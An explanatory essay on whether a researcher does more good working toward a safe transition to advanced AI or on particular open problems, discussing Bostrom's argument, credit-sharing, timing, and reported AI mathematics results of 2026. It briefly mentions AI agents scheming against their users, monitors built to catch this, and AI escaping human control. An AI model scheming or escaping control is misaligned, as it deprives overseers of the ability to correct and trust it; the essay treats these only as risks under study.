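# Working for a good transition to advanced AI or on particular open scientific problems: the case for each

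## What are the two targets, and who has to choose between them?

A gifted mathematician with perhaps ten productive years ahead of her could work on a famous conjecture or on AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Her choice is part of a wider dispute about research priorities. Some people argue that a capable researcher does more good by helping the world handle the arrival of very capable AI than by working on any single unsolved problem, because a world that handles it well will get the solutions anyway. Others answer that research makes progress by tackling clearly stated problems, that many of them cannot wait, and that "a good outcome" is too broad to work on.

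The dispute quickly became pressing. Leading AI models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023, according to *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report in the newsletter Understanding AI from the July 2026 world congress of mathematicians. In 2025 the models came close to the best school-age contestants in mathematics competitions, and in 2026 they began to settle research questions that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral statistician at Berkeley, said AI systems now solve in hours problems he had expected to work on for years (Antena 3, *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*). Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, launched an AI safety institute that September (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI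 safety institute*).

### A question with a test for success

An open problem is a stated question in mathematics or science that has no accepted answer. The most influential list dates from August 1900, when the German mathematician David Hilbert described 23 problems to a congress in Paris. In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) also argued that a good problem should be clear, easy to grasp, and difficult, yet "not completely inaccessible". Mathematicians must be able to establish that a solution is correct in a finite number of steps, from assumptions that the problem states exactly. A proof that no solution exists also settles a problem, as it did for the ancient task of squaring the circle.

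A century later, on 24 May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems and linked its list to Hilbert's. The oldest of these Millennium Prize Problems is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, and the newest is a question about computation from 1971. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, at least to someone who knows the vocabulary: every zero of the zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, has real part 1/2. According to the institute, the positions of the zeros matter because they govern how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.

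The official wording can be very exact. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) lists four statements, two of which assert that solutions break down. Proving either one requires showing that in three dimensions, with positive viscosity, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force exist for which the equations have no solution of the required kind. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution qualifies only if a suitable journal has published it, two years have passed, mathematicians in general accept it, and it answers the questions in the official description rather than closely related ones.

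Even this test requires some human judgement. Specialists took one day to certify the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but in early December 2026 the Institute had still not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

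Some open problems are also more specific than others. Four of Hilbert's 23 problems are too vague ever to be called solved, according to ProofWiki's *Definition:Hilbert 23/Historical Note*. Scientific problems outside mathematics usually fall between these and problems that a proof can settle. "Why do nerve cells die in Alzheimer's disease?" is a clear question, and experiments can confirm or refute the predictions of a proposed mechanism, but no single result settles the question as a proof would.

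### A state of the world

The other target, a good transition to advanced AI, has no official statement. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed the best human researchers across most intellectual work. The transition is the period in which such systems arrive and come to do much of the world's thinking and work. It goes well if the world avoids catastrophe and the long-run result is good.

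The first half of that definition is the firmer one. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes two ways this could happen: humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a small group could use such systems to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. Hardly anyone wants either. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates about AI, finds that disputes over existential risk are about what will happen and why, not which outcomes are desirable.

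People agree much less about what "good" means. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three camps. One sees AI as a possible catastrophe that proper alignment could turn into a force for good. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to accelerate because he believes everything good follows from growth. DAIR, a research institute critical of the large AI companies, wants technology that serves marginalised communities and wants people to refuse harmful systems even where engineers could build them. One camp may therefore see a policy as progress towards a good transition while another sees it as a setback. Some people also reject the premise that general AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that this premise is disputed, and that the dispute comes before any question of benefit or harm.

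Two people who both say they work for a good transition could rank the same projects in opposite order, depending on whether they aim to help humanity survive or to make the future better if it does. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, a small non-profit that studies the transition, illustrates the difference with numbers that are assumed, since nobody has measured them. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of not surviving, and that a future in which it does survive will be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the whole risk to survival would then gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also concedes that some measures for a better future may be in tension with reducing existential risk.

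One response is to aim for an intermediate state instead of a fixed final one. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes "viatopia", a society that has whatever it needs to steer itself towards an excellent future. This makes agreement easier, since people with different ideals may want the same preconditions, but it doesn't provide the kind of test for success that the Clay Institute can apply.

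### What work on the transition consists of

Nobody spends a working day on "the transition". People work on parts of it, and some of those parts are quite concrete.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Universities once housed most AI research, but companies and non-profits now do an increasing share of alignment work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help a determined attacker cause a catastrophe. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats this as plainly a job for government. Security means protecting AI models from theft, and protecting everyone else from attacks that AI systems carry out or assist. Governance means making rules and agreements. Christiano (2026),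 in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, asks that transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination all come soon.

Preparing institutions belongs on the list because problems would remain even if AI systems were aligned. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* names autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and the question of how to treat digital minds. Legislatures and courts have little experience with any of these.

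The contrast with open problems is weaker for individual projects, because a researcher can tell whether a particular tool works. The AI Safety Fund, for example, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One is building monitors that watch AI agents from the outside for signs of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their users did not set. Another is developing ways to detect dangerous proteins that mimic natural ones. A focused agenda goes further by organising a whole research programme around a limited set of stated problems, with agreed signs of progress.

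### A researcher, a funder and a laboratory

The mathematician has one career and cannot divide it very finely. Her skills took decades to build and may not transfer. *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's announcement of six weeks of work on AI safety in late 2025, noted that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way in. The choice also depends on taste and circumstances. *Requiem for a Field?*, a blog post about Tsimerman, calls him a very special case because he had already won the biggest award in his profession and AI companies pay far more than universities. A thirty-year-old without a permanent post who prefers building theories to solving problems could weigh the same arguments and sensibly decide otherwise.

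A funder can back both targets and has to decide how to divide its money between them. It can also choose how to pay, and the options depend partly on the target. A prize costs nothing until someone succeeds, but it requires a test of success that everyone can apply in advance, such as the Clay Institute has. A funder of work on the transition mostly has to pay for attempts and judge along the way whether they are making progress. The targets can also overlap in what a funder supports. ARIA, a British government research funder, supports mathematics and scientific modelling as a possible basis for provably safe AI under the heading *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

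An AI laboratory, meaning a company that develops the most capable systems, need not pick one conjecture, because it can run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI released 706 mathematical results together in October 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A laboratory still has to ration computing power and its staff's attention. Its decisions also affect the choice everyone else faces. According to Understanding AI, it is possible, though far from certain, that the abilities behind the Riemann proof will also speed up AI development. If they do, a laboratory that pursues mathematics is bringing the transition closer. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to pursue mathematics. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof the day after its stock-market listing, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem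 in mathematics* suggested that the proof might reassure investors.

All of them are deciding where the next researcher or dollar should go, not what should happen to a whole field. Someone can therefore think that the next brilliant number theorist should move to AI safety and that number theory should continue. They can also think that AI safety matters more than any conjecture but currently has enough applicants of a certain kind.

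### Four comparisons

Counterfactual value is the difference work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose the mathematician would prove the conjecture in 2030 and an AI system would prove it in 2032. Her proof then gives the world the result two years earlier, along with whatever people learn from how she proved it. The same comparison applies to safety work. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, which suggests that one more would count for a lot. But Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research, rose about twentyfold in three years, so an applicant who takes a place there may displace another good one.

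The size of the stakes is how much good or harm depends on the outcome. An existential catastrophe would do more harm than any theorem could do good. But one person's work changes the chance of catastrophe by a very small amount, so the comparison has to multiply the harm by that small change instead of counting it in full.

Tractability is the amount of progress expected from an extra unit of effort. Hilbert thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. Hyperdimensional similarly argues that the Biden administration defined "AI safety" so broadly, from biased algorithms to extinction, that nobody could carry out an effective policy agenda based on it. Open problems therefore start with the advantage on tractability, although someone can spend a whole career on a famous conjecture and make no progress.

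The choice depends partly on timing, since some work loses its value if it comes late. The Clay Institute set no time limit for its seven problems, but preparations for the transition are of little use after it, and nobody knows when it will happen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds, with low confidence, that AI progress will more likely either level off before general human ability or pass fairly smoothly beyond it, but does not rule out a sudden acceleration. If progress levels off, the mathematician may still be needed to work on her conjecture. If it does not, there is a case for deferral, which means leaving a question to later researchers, human or artificial, who will be better able to answer it.

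The subsumption argument extends deferral to open problems in general. The argument is that a good AI transition would bring solutions to these problems, so the goal of a good transition includes the goal of solving them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in 2014.

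## Why might a good AI transition make work on particular problems less valuable?

Bostrom gives his version of the argument in "Philosophy with a deadline", a section of the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, "Crunch time". The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), expecting it to anger many of his colleagues, and defended it. Bostrom's claims are about what a mathematician adds by proving a theorem first, and about who should be proving theorems if much more capable minds are on their way, not about whether the medallists' theorems are important.

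### What a discoverer adds

Bostrom describes a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. Suppose a theorem is worth the same amount, v, in every year that people know it. Someone who proves it in year s, when others would have proved it in year t, adds v × (t − s). Proving even a very deep theorem adds little if t is close to s.

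Advanced AI changes how much earlier we get a result by working on it now. Proving a conjecture in 2030 gives us the result thirty years earlier if the next person able to prove it would have done so in 2060, but only two years earlier if AI would have proved it in 2032.

Solving a problem even slightly sooner can matter a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls losing his father to a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. Bostrom allows for such cases. He thinks a slightly earlier solution is most likely to be very valuable when people use it at once, either for a practical purpose or as the basis for further theory. For theory, he adds, the head start matters only if the work that builds on it is itself important and urgent. For example, a lemma that opens up a branch of pure mathematics is no more urgent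 than the branch itself.

Bostrom then compares the value of getting a result sooner with the value of what the same person could have produced by working on something else. He suggests that, by this comparison, some medal winners may have spent their lives on the wrong problem, one that appealed mostly because it was famously hard.

A reader signing as Bo objected, in a comment on Häggström's post, that the value of a result depends on later uses that nobody can foresee. His example was the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that is more than a century old. Google's original method scored each web page by the scores of the pages linking to it, and the theorem guarantees that a consistent set of scores exists. Bo wrote that a fifty-year delay in proving the theorem would have made no difference to Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. Fermat's little theorem was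 centuries old before cryptographers found a use for it. Bo thought the urgency of Ebola treatments and new antibiotics was clear, but for most research he doubted that anyone could work out in advance which results are needed at once and which can wait.

Bo's examples are compatible with Bostrom's measure, but they show that it is hard to apply, because the researcher has to guess when the world will need a result. Häggström replied that researchers make such guesses anyway. Without some view of what matters, nobody could choose between proving the Riemann hypothesis and finding out whether an arbitrary interval contains an odd or an even number of primes. Advanced AI would also weaken the case for proving theorems long before they are needed, if engineers could get proofs when they needed them.

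Bo's further point is harder to answer. He argued that the real discovery in both of his examples was a new question, such as how to rank web pages, and that an AI that only solved problems people had already stated would be of limited help. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly says in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and he did not think AI systems could yet come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. This was before the proof of November 2026, but that proof answered a question a human had asked in 1859.

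### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström accepted Bostrom's measure but noticed an odd consequence. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, proved Parisi's conjecture, which gives the average cost of the cheapest way to match n workers to n jobs when the costs are random in a particular way. That average is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on up to 1/n². Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof on the same day that Linusson and Wästlund announced theirs.

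To sharpen the case, Häggström assumed that the two teams had worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either team the result would have come ten years later. He called the first assumption almost true, the second plainly false and the third pure speculation. Under these assumptions, neither team sped anything up, because the other's proof was available the same day. Each proof is therefore worthless on Bostrom's measure, even though the two together brought the result forward by ten years. A hot dog and a bun are also worth more together than apart, but that is because each is only part of a meal, whereas either proof alone contains everything that anyone wanted.

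Crediting the group helps a little, because the five authors together did bring the proof forward by ten years, even if no single author did. But by the same reasoning, a group made up of those five and someone who did no work on the proof also brought it forward by ten years.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a more exact way to share the credit. Suppose the teams arrive one after the other, in random order. The first to arrive adds ten years and the second adds nothing, so each team is credited with its average, five of the ten years. That would be a fair way to divide a prize, but it is poor advice on what to work on, because either team could have spent those months on something else and the world would have had the proof on the same day.

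For someone choosing a career, the better reply is that they must choose before they know the result. A team that saw a 10% chance of a rival finishing at the same time could expect to bring the proof forward by nine years, and that figure falls to zero only in hindsight. If the two teams had known about each other, both might have withdrawn, each believing the other would finish the proof, but they could have avoided this by talking.

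*Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that whoever solves a problem also frees the person who would have solved it later. The two teams finished together, so neither freed the other. Had one finished a year earlier, the slower team could have spent that year on different work, and the faster team could have claimed some credit for that work.

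Most of these considerations count against the mathematician's work when her rival is an AI system. She can't assume that the system is unlikely to settle the conjecture soon after she does. The laboratory running it won't avoid the conjecture just because she has started on it. And if she settles it first, the time she saves is machine time, which may be much cheaper than hers.

### Leaving questions to more capable successors

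Bostrom's second step starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human thinker. He expects it to outperform today's researchers on fundamental questions in science and philosophy, and thinks even moderately enhanced human minds would too. He therefore proposes leaving some of the "eternal questions" to these successors. In the meantime, people can work on the more pressing task of raising the chance that competent successors will exist at all. Bostrom calls this work high-impact philosophy and high-impact mathematics.

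The proposal depends on a difference between timeless problems and time-sensitive ones. An answer to what reality is ultimately made of would be welcome in 2040 or in 2060, but people need to know how to control a superintelligent system before they build one. Some old philosophical questions may also be urgent. One reader in the group behind *Superintelligence 29* objected that philosophy was the last subject anyone should put off, because the hardest questions in the book are about what "value" even means.

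Bostrom limits the claim a good deal in a footnote. He suggests only that "at the margin" some of the best minds might want to move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference. Their work might still involve proving theorems. He isn't suggesting that nobody should work on pure mathematics or philosophy, or that these subjects are especially wasteful compared with the rest of academia. He thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without any thought of usefulness.

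This restriction answers the complaint that Bostrom's advice would leave the world without mathematics. Another member of the reading group asked whether the violinists on the Titanic should have stopped playing to save more lives. Under the restriction in Bostrom's footnote, most of them could have kept playing. The restriction also means that the advice could stop applying if enough people took it, because safety research would reach diminishing returns and the next mathematician might do more good by staying in mathematics. A reader who generally agreed with Bostrom made this point at the time, and added that diseases few people study also deserved more effort.

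### The subsumption argument in five premises

Bostrom leaves several assumptions unstated. For a particular open problem and a particular researcher, the full argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will be able to solve the problem.
2. Waiting for it to do so costs little.
3. Someone will direct the AI to the problem.
4. The answer will reach people in a form they value.
5. The researcher can affect how the transition goes.

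If all five hold, she has a good reason to work on the transition instead of the problem. How well they hold varies a lot from problem to problem.

The claim about ability looks safest in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory or patients. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and his examples include proving unsolved theorems. He thinks that in other fields, once intelligence is plentiful, other things will limit progress. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator faster. Some systems are also chaotic, which means that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. The standard example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity.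 Amodei expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could usually forecast such systems only marginally further ahead than people can today.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows another way AI can depend on more than intelligence. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check one by one. Hassabis says he looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, but the data existed only because structural biologists had spent decades using expensive equipment to work out about 150,000 structures, which Hassabis says was "just about enough". If they had left protein structure to a future AI, it would have had nothing to learn from. In fields like theirs, work on particular problems helps make a later AI solution possible.

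AI progress could also level off before AI systems match the best researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mathematician sees an 80% chance that AI would prove her conjecture two years after she would, and a 20% chance that AI stalls and another person would prove it forty years after she would. She can then expect to bring the result forward by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 years. More than four-fifths of that comes from the chance that AI stalls. Even a modest chance of a stall can therefore make work on a problem much more valuable than a confident forecast of AI would imply, at least if few other people could solve it.

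### The cost of waiting

The harm done by a delay depends on what people suffer while they wait. Waiting for the answer to a question about prime numbers usually does very little harm, but waiting for a cure for a disease does much more. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. His 2014 advice was about eternal questions, and it doesn't imply that people should stop looking for a malaria vaccine until advanced AI arrives.

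Waiting also has a bigger downside where answers depend on slow physical processes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to be done in sequence, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years in one, because he thinks experiments have an irreducible delay even if a laboratory can run many at once.

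Some slow experiments are worth starting now, whatever one expects of AI. Suppose a question about ageing requires researchers to follow the same people for twenty years. An AI that arrives in year ten can design a better study, but it will have the first ten years of data only if researchers have already collected them. Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways round some of these limits, such as laboratory methods that replace live animals or reliable markers of ageing that allow shorter trials. That would lower the value of the long study, but nobody can count on it when deciding whether to begin one.

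The clearest exceptions to deferring research are questions we need to answer to handle the transition itself. Bostrom directs theorists towards these questions in a footnote.

### Who asks, and who receives the answer

An AI that could solve a problem will work on it only if somebody with access to the AI wants the answer. That is fairly likely for famous conjectures, because a laboratory that settles one gets headlines, but less likely for diseases of poor countries. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis said that pharmaceutical companies neglect these diseases because they can't make money from them. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, will make research cheap enough for it to take on some of them as philanthropy. This may well happen, but it depends on the company's success and later choices,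 which a capable AI doesn't guarantee.

Hassabis also thinks commercial pressure has changed what AI companies do. He had imagined a series of specialised scientific systems like AlphaFold while general AI was still some way off. Then chatbots worked surprisingly well and became very valuable products. There "should be 20 AlphaFolds" by now, he said in the interview. That there aren't suggests we shouldn't assume AI will be applied to the most important scientific questions unless somebody directs it there. On the other hand, as capable systems become cheaper, the priorities of an AI company's management matter less, because a botanist with an obscure question and an ordinary subscription could put it to the AI herself.

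After a problem is solved, the solution still has to reach people. DeepMind published the predicted structures of all 200 million known proteins in a free database, with an estimate of how reliable each part of a structure is. According to Hassabis, three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. He said it was easy to decide to give the structures away, but that they would have been hugely valuable as company property and that not every company would have done the same. A treatment also has to pass trials, and someone has to make it and pay for it. Amodei says nuclear power and supersonic flight work well but have had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or what he considers misplaced fears.

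If mathematicians mainly want to understand why a theorem is true, a correct proof that none of them can follow gives them only part of what they want. Häggström considered this objection in 2014 and rejected it, but it is important enough to discuss separately.

The remaining question is how much the researcher can influence the transition. Bostrom recommends work that would be good under many different assumptions and in which extra effort produces a lot of extra progress. When his book was new, some leading AI researchers thought there was no such work to do on AI risk. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to fighting overpopulation on Mars: the problem might become real one day, but he didn't know how anyone could usefully work on it now. A member of the reading group agreed that technical work was hard at that stage, but objected that overpopulation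 on Mars would be obvious when it came. People might easily miss the moment when safety work became possible, and that moment might come too late.

Ng's argument is weaker now than when he made it. Amodei now says that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, and that slowing down then would have made little sense. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. So there is useful work to do, but that doesn't mean a particular number theorist can do it, or do it better than the person who would otherwise have the job. If she can't, the rest of the argument may still give her a reason to stop working on her conjecture, but not a reason to take up AI safety.

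### Capable AI is not the same as a good transition

People who make the subsumption argument often don't separate the claim that sufficiently capable AI will solve the problem from the claim that this will happen only if the transition goes well.

If only the claim about capability is true, the mathematician should expect AI to settle her conjecture without her. She then has a reason to wait and use her time for something else, such as teaching, studying malaria, working on a problem that AI is less suited to, or learning the violin. She would have a reason to choose AI safety in particular only if the claim about the transition were also true and she had some influence over the transition.

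Häggström's post shows how easily the argument for working on a good transition can merge with an argument for building more capable AI. He summarises the view as saying that the more efficient way to advance mathematics is to help develop AI, or technologies that enhance human minds, so that the next generation of mathematicians can make discoveries more easily. That summary would equally support joining a laboratory to build better models. Bo asked what made this better than an old proposal to favour computational mathematics. Häggström answered that he very much doubted the wisdom of a general drive for more AI research, and didn't think Bostrom was arguing for one either. He thought far too small a share of AI research dealt with avoiding a catastrophe once the breakthrough came. That is a case for safety work, and it depends on how the transition goes as well as on what the AI can do.

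AI can often solve open problems even if the transition does not go well. An Anthropic model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when nobody knew whether the transition would go well, and that is still unknown. AI systems can produce proofs before they are powerful enough to cause the worst harms. A system that had escaped human control could presumably also keep proving theorems, though humans might not survive to read them.

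The claim is much stronger for problems that need a working society. A cure for Alzheimer's disease requires laboratories, trial volunteers, factories and hospitals, and a catastrophe halfway through would stop the work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explains that his earlier essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks and applied AI with skill and compassion. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade therefore assumes that things go well.

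The outcome of the AI transition affects the value even of theorems that are already proved. If knowing a theorem is worth something each year, its total value depends on how many years there are people around to know it. A catastrophe in 2040 would cut short the value of a human proof from 2030 just as it would that of a machine proof from 2032. So a mathematician who cares only about mathematics has some reason to want a good transition. But if the worry is extinction, the lost value of theorems is a small part of the harm, and most people who work on AI safety would do so even if every conjecture were already settled. The subsumption argument is mainly useful as an answer to researchers who feel that moving to AI safety would betray their subject.

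### How laboratories reach a different conclusion

When Hassabis and his co-founders presented DeepMind to investors in 2010, their business plan had two steps: "solve intelligence", then "use it to solve everything else". In the interview that McDowell published, he recalled that the investors were confused, but the founders meant it. By "everything else" he meant all the big questions of science. There were too many to answer in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts with every one.

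This is close to Bostrom's reasoning, since both men saw that the indirect route could be quicker than working on the questions one at a time. But "solve intelligence" meant building general AI, while Bostrom was asking people to make sure that such AI would be a competent successor. Which looks more urgent depends heavily on how much harm waiting does. Someone thinking about metaphysics can accept AI arriving later and work on making it safe, while someone thinking about cancer may have the same view of what AI will be able to do and conclude that it should come as soon as possible.

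Bostrom examines this second line of thought in his 2026 paper, where he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient can die while waiting. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best delay is usually a few years at most. For many of the settings he tried, the best course is to reach very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He leaves future generations for later work, and they are the main reason other writers accept much longer delays. He now recommends less waiting than a reader who knows only his 2014 text might expect, but the two texts are compatible, because in 2014 he was asking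 what a thinker should work on and in 2026 he is asking when people should launch a technology.

Amodei gives a different reason in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He and his company talk more about AI's risks than its benefits because market forces drive the basic development of AI. Many of the benefits therefore seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, while people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. This applies Bostrom's point about the margin to AI itself. One more safety researcher may make more of a difference than one more enthusiast for AI's benefits, since the cures will come without that enthusiast.

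This reasoning is awkward for a company that builds AI. If the benefits are coming anyway, one laboratory's models bring them forward only by its lead over its competitors, which on Bostrom's measure may be a matter of months. Amodei replies that it matters who gets there first. In his essay of September 2026, he argues that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. That reply concerns safety and power, and doesn't show that any particular disease would go uncured without Anthropic.

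The heads of the laboratories have mixed views about speed. Hassabis said in June 2026 that, had it been up to him, researchers would have built general AI in something like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, checking each step. It might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have brought benefits in the meantime. People racing to build general AI and people who advise waiting for it both tend to overlook this third option of building AI for one scientific problem, which can help with that problem before advanced AI exists. Hassabis thinks competition between companies, and between the United States and China, has made this approach much harder.

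Amodei went further in September. He still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers use it for alignment. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support for the proposal. A delay of a year or two would matter very little to someone waiting for a theorem, but about 62 million people die each year at the rate Bostrom gives, and nobody knows how many of them earlier AI would save.

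## What has AI done to famous open problems so far?

When Bostrom wrote in 2014, nobody could yet test the claim that AI would be able to solve open problems. Between May and December 2026, AI systems helped to disprove two old conjectures and prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI claimed a solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem. These cases differ a lot in how much people contributed and in how sure anyone can be of the answer.

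### Two counterexamples

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid give nearly 2n such pairs. Erdős found that a more carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result in their subject up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. One week later, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. They evidently understood the argument well enough to reuse it, and because they did so quickly, even a short head start can be worth something on Bostrom's measure.

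The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he credited to the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map acts on lists of three numbers and its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

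Anyone with algebra software can check this by computing the determinant and plugging in the points. It is much less clear how much of the discovery was Alpöge's, because he hasn't explained how he and Claude found the map. He announced it in a tweet on a Sunday night, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

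The Jacobian conjecture is still open for lists of two numbers, a case mathematicians have studied especially closely. But the counterexample also shows that the Dixmier conjecture, a statement about algebras of differential operators, is false in three or more dimensions, which nobody had asked Claude about. This follows because mathematicians had already shown that if the Dixmier conjecture were true in a given dimension, the Jacobian conjecture would be true in that dimension too.

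That summer, AI still seemed unlikely to solve the most famous problems. The Decoder reported that it had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's new model, Astra, had failed on all six remaining Millennium problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought more computing power could change that, and by September the company was trying it.

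### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid always keeps moving smoothly, or whether the equations can break down after a finite time, for example because the speed at some point grows without limit. In September OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had resolved a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Both breakdown statements in the Clay Institute's official description allow such a force, so this version could count for the prize if the proof meets the other conditions. It would still leave open whether the equations can break down without an outside force. Proving that they can would be a stronger result.

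Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on this problem for a year, Alpöge in a personal capacity. On 31 August Alpöge tweeted the words "Augustus Mirabilis". People at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, which gave OpenAI a particular reason to try this one. The next day, according to the Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on a group of mathematical problems. It presented its Navier–Stokes solution a week later. It reportedly used 10,000 agents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts.

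Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following with help from Claude and OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Some people went further and claimed that OpenAI had used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reported.

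The dispute matters for the choice between working on open problems and working on the transition. If the agents found the route independently, the two mathematicians' year of work brought the result forward by almost nothing. But if the agents depended on the mathematicians' ideas, that year made the agents' week of work possible, and the proof might have come much later without it. Even by OpenAI's account, the mathematicians had some influence, since ETV Bharat reports the company as saying that it went after the problem because it had heard that rivals were close.

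It also isn't clear that the AI cost less than a mathematician would have. OpenAI spent a few million dollars, enough to pay a mathematician for decades, but that money covered several problems, and OpenAI got its answer in days.

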